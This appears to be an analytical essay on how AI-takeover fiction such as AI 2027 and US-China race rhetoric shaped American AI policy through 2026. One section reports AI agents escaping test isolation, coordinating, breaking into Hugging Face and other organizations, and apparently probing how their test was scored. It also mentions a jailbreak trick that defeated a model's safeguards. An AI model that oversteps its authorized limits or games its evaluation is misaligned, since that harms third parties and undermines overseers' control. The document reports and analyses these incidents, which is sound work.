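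### The argument over the interview

A few months after the interview, a blogger who writes as SE Gyges used it as evidence against the authors in an online debate. Gyges argued that, whatever the authors intended, people were taking *AI 2027* as a recommendation, and as "a cautionary tale about competition with China" rather than about unsafe AI. Gyges wrote that if the authors had hoped to make the White House take a pause seriously, they seemed to have failed completely.

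Gyges partly blamed the rewriting, saying that to make the story entertaining, the authors had filled it with thriller material about China, which overwhelmed the parts about safety. Gyges also found it suspicious that only an American AI ever turns out safe in the plot, so that making AI safe and making sure America wins become the same goal. In the slowdown ending, the government shuts down OpenBrain's competitors and gives their computers to OpenBrain, which Gyges thought read like a business plan for OpenAI, where Kokotajlo had worked.

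One reply was that Gyges had read Vance uncharitably. American policymakers had treated every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so they would have thought about AI that way without Kokotajlo's help. Given that, a vice president who could even conceive of a pause because AI might escape control was "an immensely positive outcome for any single piece of writing." The response was that "the pause loses 100 times out of 100" if officials have to choose between pausing and beating China.

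Another defender argued that the authors cared about whether the first superintelligence was safe, not which country built it. If China slowed down and America didn't, the defender said, the American AI would be the one to destroy the world. That is a fair reading of the authors' reasoning. But the defender also said that China doesn't pause in either ending, which is true but leaves out that China offers a pause treaty in the race ending and the American President turns it down. A busy official could easily miss the offer too, if a sympathetic reader who could quote the footnotes left it out.

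Gyges is right about much of the text. The Chinese theft is memorable, and the United States is the only country that benefits from caution. Gyges's claim about the text's reception is much weaker, because the main example is one man who had talked about the arms race before anyone asked him about a pause. The defenders are right that he was already close to favoring a race. But his "I don't know" is little to celebrate, and he immediately followed it with a reason not to pause.

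Researchers could learn more from an experiment than from this debate. They could give one group of readers the race ending, a second the slowdown ending, and a third a version in which the rival is another American company. Before and after the reading, they would ask everyone whether they supported building faster, pausing alone or pausing by treaty. If only the third group moved toward a pause, Gyges would be right to blame the Chinese plot. If all three groups kept their earlier opinions, the problem would lie more with the readers than with the story. The readers should include congressional or agency staff, who are more likely than the students in the Colbert study to have a policy to defend.

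### Other readers

Some readers of *AI 2027* focused first on something other than China. The headline on Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo included the phrase "Total A.I. Domination," and the line under it read "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario." The newspaper's editors evidently thought that jobs and survival would attract more readers than China would. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, recommended the scenario on its website as a way to "notice important questions" and illustrate emerging risks, and he did not mention China either.

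People who work on national security paid attention to both the geopolitics in the story and the problem of controlling AI. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, had Kokotajlo and Lifland on its podcast soon after the release. In describing the future they imagine, the host first mentioned AI systems "shaping geopolitics," then the questions of alignment, oversight and control that world leaders would have to face. He said some people had praised the authors' creativity and clarity, while others had "raised an eyebrow or two" at their speculation.

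The harshest reading comes from a speaker in *Nathan Goes to China #3*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution about US-China relations. According to the show notes, he says that *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* "hyperstition the race." A hyperstition is a fiction that helps to make itself true, so he is accusing both works of helping to cause the race they describe. Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny in a footnote that they sought this effect. The pairing is unfair in one respect, because Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to win the race, while Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote an ending in which racing kills everyone. But a Chinese official who read either work would learn that well-connected Americans expect China to steal American models and the US government to retaliate, and might start preparing for a race whatever the authors thought of racing.

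### AI 2040: Plan A

Kokotajlo accepted that the first story left something out. In 2025 he said that *AI 2027* depicts "an incompetent government being puppeted/captured by corporate lobbyists," and that he and his colleagues were working on a version with a competent one. He later told Lawfare that people who have no plan say they will muddle through, and that perhaps *AI 2027* shows what muddling through would look like. He made both statements after publication, when the authors knew that some readers had misread the story. But the statements are consistent with the box in the original text, in which the authors refused to endorse many of the choices in either ending.

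In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, published the promised recommendations as a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. The group announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In the scenario, superintelligence would appear in 2030 without government action, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040 by agreeing to slow down, under terms that let each check on the other. The group described this as "plausible enough to aim for."

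Under Plan A, computing power keeps growing while the governments hold back improvements in algorithms, the methods that determine how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing. Researchers must publish their ideas. As one reader of the plan understood it, the group expects the treaty to break down eventually. The treaty's length therefore matters less than whether research on making AI safe gets ahead of research on making it powerful while the treaty lasts.

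Vance had asked whether China would pause if America did. *AI 2027* has no good answer, but much of Plan A depends on one, which is that neither country has to rely on the other's word if each can see what the other is building. The authors have therefore done some of what Kingdon's specialists do, by drafting a proposal before politicians look for one.

Most early critics who replied to the announcement thought the plan was too weak. One argued that controlling large data centers would not be enough, because researchers who could talk freely would probably discover a way to make an AI dangerous even on modest hardware. This critic wanted governments to punish people who spread new knowledge about AI, as they already do with knowledge about nuclear weapons, and wanted Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

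One of the authors replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was, though he was open to something stricter if governments were willing. Another participant argued that if officials from both countries learned of an extremely efficient method, each government could secretly run it, and neither could be sure that the other had not. That would bring back the distrust the treaty was supposed to remove. The critic conceded that this would still be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

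Others disagreed about what to limit. A contributor who had spent months on the project preferred heavy restrictions on computing power, and thought that in many cases these alone could gain 15 to 30 years, even if algorithms kept improving. Some wanted a longer halt, which the scenario includes as an alternative called Plan S. An author conceded that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A." One supporter of a long halt hoped people could use the time to make later generations more intelligent, but the author thought that raising everyone's intelligence that way within thirty years would be almost impossible.

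The debate over *AI 2027* had been about China and whether a pause was thinkable. The debate over Plan A was about how long a pause should last and what it should cover. Stating the remedy probably helped cause this shift, since it gave critics a specific plan to criticize. But these critics were already afraid of AI, and several thought extinction likely, so they would have favored a slowdown anyway. Their reactions don't show how an official who wants to beat China would read Plan A.

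The speaker who accused *AI 2027* of promoting the race is a slightly better test, because he disliked that story. The show notes of The Cognitive Revolution link *AI 2040* to the phrase "mutually assured deniability of compute," which presumably means that each side could cut off the other's computing power if the agreement failed. He saw a contest in the first scenario and then found a way to manage one in the second. The authors would have wanted that kind of change, but a phrase in a list of references does not show whether he thinks the mechanism would work.

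The most telling sign from officials would be one of them answering Vance's question by citing the plan's inspections. *AI 2040* had been out for only about three months by early October 2026, and even a favorable reception inside a government might take longer than that to appear in a bill or a negotiating position.

A government that already wants to race could also use the new scenario. A clear label does not prevent this, as Reagan's use of *The Day After* showed. An official could accept the forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 without a treaty, decide that no treaty is coming, and conclude that the country has four years to get there first. Even an official who wanted the treaty might worry that it would break down, and try to make sure that his own country is ahead if it does.

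## Takeover fears in American race and security policy

American officials and companies were talking about an AI race with China eight years before *AI 2027* came out, so that story cannot have started the talk. But books about AI takeover are older still, and some of their ideas reached the officials who restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. Those officials seem to have borrowed several beliefs from the takeover literature, but not its central one, that people might lose control of AI.

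### The race story before *AI 2027*

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race date from that year, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer. The article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and two others.

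Companies soon used the fear of falling behind China to seek government money and argue against regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch." Altman had suggested a Manhattan Project for AI to Elon Musk in 2015. In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data, he said that restricting technology such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

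The defense contractors Palantir and Scale AI used China to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That year, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." Both arguments could persuade people who did not believe that machines might escape control.

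In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) calls the policy they supported the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. It makes sense only if a burst of unregulated development produces a lasting lead, regulation greatly slows developers, and the lead adds more to security than oversight would. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation," without European-style regulations. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it did not become law.

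A self-interested warning can still be correct, and China does want to lead in AI. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies." Abiri thinks a milder form of the Regulation Sacrifice exists in Beijing too. In 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a plan to license generative AI services in advance, although they kept strict content rules and required security assessments.

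There is less evidence that the Chinese government is racing toward AGI. Transformer points out that the government's main plan for AI doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and calls the US-China race for global dominance largely a fiction. On this view, the race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

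Government plans are imperfect evidence of intentions, and several Chinese companies openly say they want to build AGI. But if the passage is right about who is racing, restrictions on China would do little to relieve the pressure on American developers.

Ó hÉigeartaigh has made a version of this argument for years. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of race rhetoric as well as of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The rhetoric continued in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and in July 2025, when the Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race."

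### What the race story borrowed

The best evidence that takeover warnings influenced this policy comes from the chip controls. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to that equipment and to the most advanced chips. According to *WIRED*, as summarized by Transformer, a small group of officials did much of the work. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Bostrom's institute in Oxford.

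Matheny knew the takeover literature and helped make the policy, but his career does not show why he favored it. Chips also matter for weapons and surveillance, and a specialist in existential risk could support the controls to slow AI development in at least one country.

After ChatGPT came out that November, officials became more worried about AGI, and three beliefs spread in Washington. They were that AGI would arrive soon, that progress would then be sudden, and that whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage," a lead so large that nobody could catch up. All three appear in *AI 2027*, and the third was in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites his book for the idea that the first to reach superintelligence might take over the world.

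Bostrom's further claim, that the winner might be unable to control what it had built, had less influence on the race story. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that senior Biden officials had told them privately that every move was meant to keep China from getting ahead. The reporters listed the officials' other worries as ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, and did not mention loss of control. Their summary suggests that the officials feared China's progress more than losing control of AI, although the two journalists may have left things out, and the same administration had ordered companies to report their safety tests.

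The borrowed beliefs favor a treaty only when they include the fear of takeover. In the earlier payoff example, a joint pause was worth more than racing. If every takeover risk is set to zero, racing is worth 0.76, a joint pause 0.6 and pausing alone 0.2. An official who expects a decisive advantage but no takeover would therefore turn down a joint pause even if China could be trusted to keep it.

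Some of President Trump's advisers have since given up the other beliefs too. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that America wins if "the world runs on the American technology stack," and thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. In 2025 the administration angered national security experts by letting Nvidia resume selling one type of AI chip to China, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

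The race story continued after its connection with the takeover literature ended. It began without the belief that AGI was near, and it continued under officials who rejected that belief. Takeover warnings probably contributed more to the attempt to keep advanced chips from China than to the wish to win the race.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) give the warnings a larger role. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI developers and safety organizations have used both the arms race and "existential" risks to hurry AI into military use. They contrast this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a former Manhattan Project engineer, held that experts should calculate a technology's danger and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI developers now make both judgments themselves, and use words such as "safety" and "red-teaming" in ways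 that hide how little they have proved.

This account plausibly explains how language about catastrophe could make a military system seem better tested than it is. It is less convincing on why the Pentagon wanted AI. In 2019, Defense Secretary Mark Esper was already urging technology companies to work with the military, citing China's ambitions.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, with a pro-AI manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen and a statement by critics of AI's present harms. In their view, all three treat the future as largely settled and so leave fewer policies to consider. The race story also assumes inevitability. But this shared premise did not lead the institute and Andreessen to the same policy, since the institute wants governments to halt or strictly limit AI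 development and Andreessen opposes regulation.

### Two texts that ask for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wanted the race story's conclusion from the start. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), argues that superintelligence would give its owner complete military dominance. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive.

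He takes loss of control seriously. He thinks developers might have to stop for six months during the most rapid progress to make sure they could trust their systems. A country with a two-year lead could "cash in" part of it for such a pause, while a country with a two-month lead would have no time to spare. He calls a treaty on safety "fanciful" because, if a few months' lead were decisive, each side could gain too much by secretly starting a crash program. He proposes that America get so far ahead that China knows it has lost, and then offer it a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

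Anthropic takes a similar position but is more cautious about the word "race," which it says falsely implies a finish line. Its *2028* (2026), published on May 14, describes two possible futures. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away. In the other, the gaps remain, Chinese models are only a few months behind, Chinese hackers are a more serious threat, and cheap Chinese systems spread through much of the world. Because the paper is meant to make readers avoid the second future, its description of that future resembles warning fiction. No AI escapes human control in either scenario.

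Anthropic asks for action against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. It also wants the government to deter distillation, in which a company trains its own model on large amounts of another model's output. These measures would help Anthropic against its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but doesn't make the argument wrong.

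Officials who cite either text to justify an American lead are using it as its author intended. If Congress quoted Anthropic's second scenario when tightening the chip controls, that would be uptake but not misdirection. The same is true of the Review Commission's November 2024 recommendation, if Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay influenced it. An official who used either text to oppose all safety testing would be misusing it, because both authors want an American lead partly for the sake of safety.

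### Whether a lead would make AI safer

Anthropic argues that companies in a close race release models sooner and test them less, and that governments hesitate to regulate because they fear falling behind. It adds that China's laboratories do less about safety. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures concern people misusing AI rather than AI escaping control, but they suggest that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. The race models described earlier also support Anthropic's view that a close race is dangerous.

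Abiri doubts that a lead would last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months. An analyst at the Lowy Institute expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely even if an American one reaches superintelligence first, much as other countries followed the United States in building the nuclear bomb. Anthropic replies that China has kept up through smuggled chips, overseas data centers and distillation, all of which the American government could restrict. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both sides may be right about the evidence, because a gap in computing power may take several years to affect the quality of models.

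The attempt to get ahead could also cause the close race that Anthropic wants to avoid. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. They also see a risk of war, because if one country seemed about to gain the power to destroy the other's nuclear forces, the weaker side might strike first or let machines decide when to launch. Some experts doubt that even superintelligence could find every submarine, but a government in a crisis might act on a mistaken fear. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous."

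In July 2025 the researcher Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the American Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance," made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. That is one person's remark, but it describes a harm that people miss if they consider only who is ahead.

An American company with a lead over China would still face competition from other American companies. Chip controls on China do not change Anthropic's competition with OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government deals with this by shutting down OpenBrain's domestic rivals. In Anthropic's first scenario, a few American laboratories remain at the frontier, and they would still have reason to hurry unless they agreed among themselves or the government set rules for all of them.

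Finally, someone has to be willing to give up part of the lead. A week after Anthropic published its paper, President Trump called off the signing of an order on testing powerful models. *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (Binkley, 2026) reports that he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead." Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want a lead so that America has time to be careful, but Trump treated care as a threat to the lead, and a longer lead might not change his mind.

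### Protecting humanity or the nation

In 2009 Buzan and Wæver introduced the word *macrosecuritization* for claims that something larger than a single state, such as a civilization or all of humanity, is in danger. If many governments accept such a claim, they start to treat their own disputes as part of the larger threat, as they did with local wars during the Cold War. A warning about AI takeover is an attempt at macrosecuritization, because the AI would threaten Americans and Chinese alike. In the race story, the danger is the rival nation, and one's own nation is what needs protection.

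Both stories are about survival, so officials can keep the language of one while adopting the policy of the other. In spring 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard." He applied the safety advocates' term to a danger from other countries.

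Sears found that attempts to protect humanity fail when the great powers fear each other more than the common danger. That finding fits this case, but it makes timing important, because fear of a rival can fade or grow and a common danger becomes more convincing when something goes wrong. A government can also use national security powers to protect more than the nation, as Biden's AI order showed.

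### Biden's order and *Mission: Impossible*

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023. The Associated Press reported that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The villain is an AI called the Entity, which has escaped its makers and sinks a submarine at the start of the film. Governments compete to capture it and use it as a weapon, while the hero wants to destroy it. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched the film with Biden and said it gave the president plenty more to worry about.

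Reed was describing a president who was already concerned. Biden had seen fake images of himself and heard how AI could imitate a voice, and in July 2023 the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies. Biden is not known to have asked a question like the one Reagan asked after watching *WarGames*. The film may have made him more eager to sign, but the policy was already well under way.

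According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026), the order used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies report their safety tests. Companies had to send the reports to the Commerce Department if their models were trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In *AI 2027*, the President uses the same law against OpenBrain's rivals. A security law can support either oversight or racing, so its use does not show which policy a government is pursuing.

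The order didn't require anyone to slow down. It was a restraint only in that officials would learn about a danger in time to act. Even so, it went further than some critics of takeover fears wanted. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* cites the order in complaining that regulation is turning toward theoretical future systems while people suffer from AI that already exists. If so, takeover fears had led to oversight in 2023. The race story was then the reason for ending a policy that fear of dangerous AI had helped produce. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, and his administration said that such requirements threatened American leadership in technology.

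### A testing order shaped by hacking

By the spring of 2026, the same administration was preparing its own order. In April, Anthropic had given a limited group of partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses. Banks and government officials worried about what would happen when others had such a model. Some cybersecurity experts told Reuters that fears of unlimited hacking were exaggerated.

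Under the draft order, companies would have voluntarily given the government their most powerful models between 14 and 90 days before release. The National Security Agency would have evaluated the models in secret, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Congress had curbed the agency's authority over civilian computers after *WarGames*, but the draft would have given it a role in examining civilian products.

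On May 21 Trump postponed the signing, giving competition with China as his reason. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* also cites a report by the news site Semafor that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had pushed for the delay. All three men had a financial interest in releasing models quickly.

Trump signed a weaker version of the draft order within two weeks. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that it asks companies for up to 30 days to assess a model before release. National security agencies could get early access to the models most capable of hacking, but the government has no power to approve or block a release, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026). The final order cut the draft's maximum review period by two-thirds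 but kept a role for the security agencies.

A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop this was because the administration had opposed guardrails so strongly that it had no other word for testing models before they could do harm. Describing the danger as hacking let officials support a kind of testing they had rejected as regulation. It also left out models that might be dangerous for other reasons, such as concealing their aims.

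### The July break-ins and what followed

In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), published that August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests.

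These agents pursued a goal by means their developers had not authorized, which is a mild form of what takeover stories describe. They did not try to take over anything beyond the systems they attacked.

OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. Amodei's position had changed a good deal since 2023, when, according to Abiri, he told Congress that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

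Trump refused the executives' request for a slowdown. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he sees AI as a contest with China, and that he and his allies dismissed the executives' concerns as overblown or self-serving. Rendall and colleagues quote a statement he made that month: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The suspicion of self-interest is reasonable, since a company near the front might like a slowdown that also stops its rivals. But in rejecting the request, Trump was using the same argument about China that several of these executives had made against regulation.

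In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. It also shelved the October release of another model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests. On September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next day Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes."

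Three days later he and six technology companies signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. On October 4 Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force," according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026).

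| Date in 2026 | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Trump postpones the order on testing models | Racing |
| June 2 | Voluntary testing order, with early access for security agencies | Security control |
| August | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Restraint by companies |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace, and Altman agrees | Call for restraint |
| Mid-September | Trump rejects a slowdown | Racing |
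| Late September | OpenAI pauses training again and shelves a model | Restraint by a company |
| September 25 | Dialogue and incident channel with China | Possible step toward joint restraint |
| September 29 | Voluntary White House accord | Oversight, without a limit on development |
| October 4 | Intelligence director put in charge of a new force | Security control |

Choosing an intelligence director to lead the force counts as security control because of who he is, but little is known yet about what the force will do. He might use it to protect American models from theft or to inspect them for signs of misalignment. If it does both, how it divides its work between them will matter more than what it is called.

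Some of the largest AI companies asked for a slower pace, and the government refused. This contradicts the prediction, based on the meatpackers' behavior, that companies would accept testing but fight any limit on what they may build. The record supports another prediction, that governments would choose familiar measures, since voluntary commitments, auditors and talks all already existed.

### Incidents and stories

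Officials and companies cited real events or China as reasons for most of these decisions. Concern about Mythos led to the June order. The companies paused training after their own systems had broken into other people's computers. Trump talked about America's lead over China in May, before the break-ins, and in almost the same words in September, after them. The incidents did not change his view of a slowdown, though they may have made him more willing to sign the accord and open talks with China.

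No official in these accounts cites *AI 2027* or another takeover story. Vance had very likely read *AI 2027* a year earlier, but he is not known to have brought it into these decisions. Reporters rarely ask officials what they have been reading, so the absence of a citation is weaker evidence than a memo like Hopkins's on *The Day After* would be.

Stories and other warnings may have affected how the companies understood what happened in July. Altman had praised Bostrom's book in 2015, and many people who work on AI safety have spent years imagining machines that evade their makers' controls, so they were likely to see the break-ins as an early sign of something worse. But any company whose product attacked another company would have had good reason to stop and repair it, if only to avoid lawsuits. That reasoning is a weaker explanation for the call for the whole industry to slow down, which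 the earlier warnings probably influenced more.

The government has responded much as it did to *WarGames*. The July break-ins raised two problems, that AI systems can get into other people's computers and that they may act against instructions. The June order had dealt only with hacking. The September accord requires companies to control their systems better but lets them decide how fast to build. Garekar judged in mid-September that major safety legislation and global cooperation were unlikely before a major incident. The dialogue with China was announced ten days later, and its next exchange is due by November. If the two governments use the dialogue to discuss how to stop an AI that neither controls, they will be addressing the part of the takeover warnings that the race story left out.
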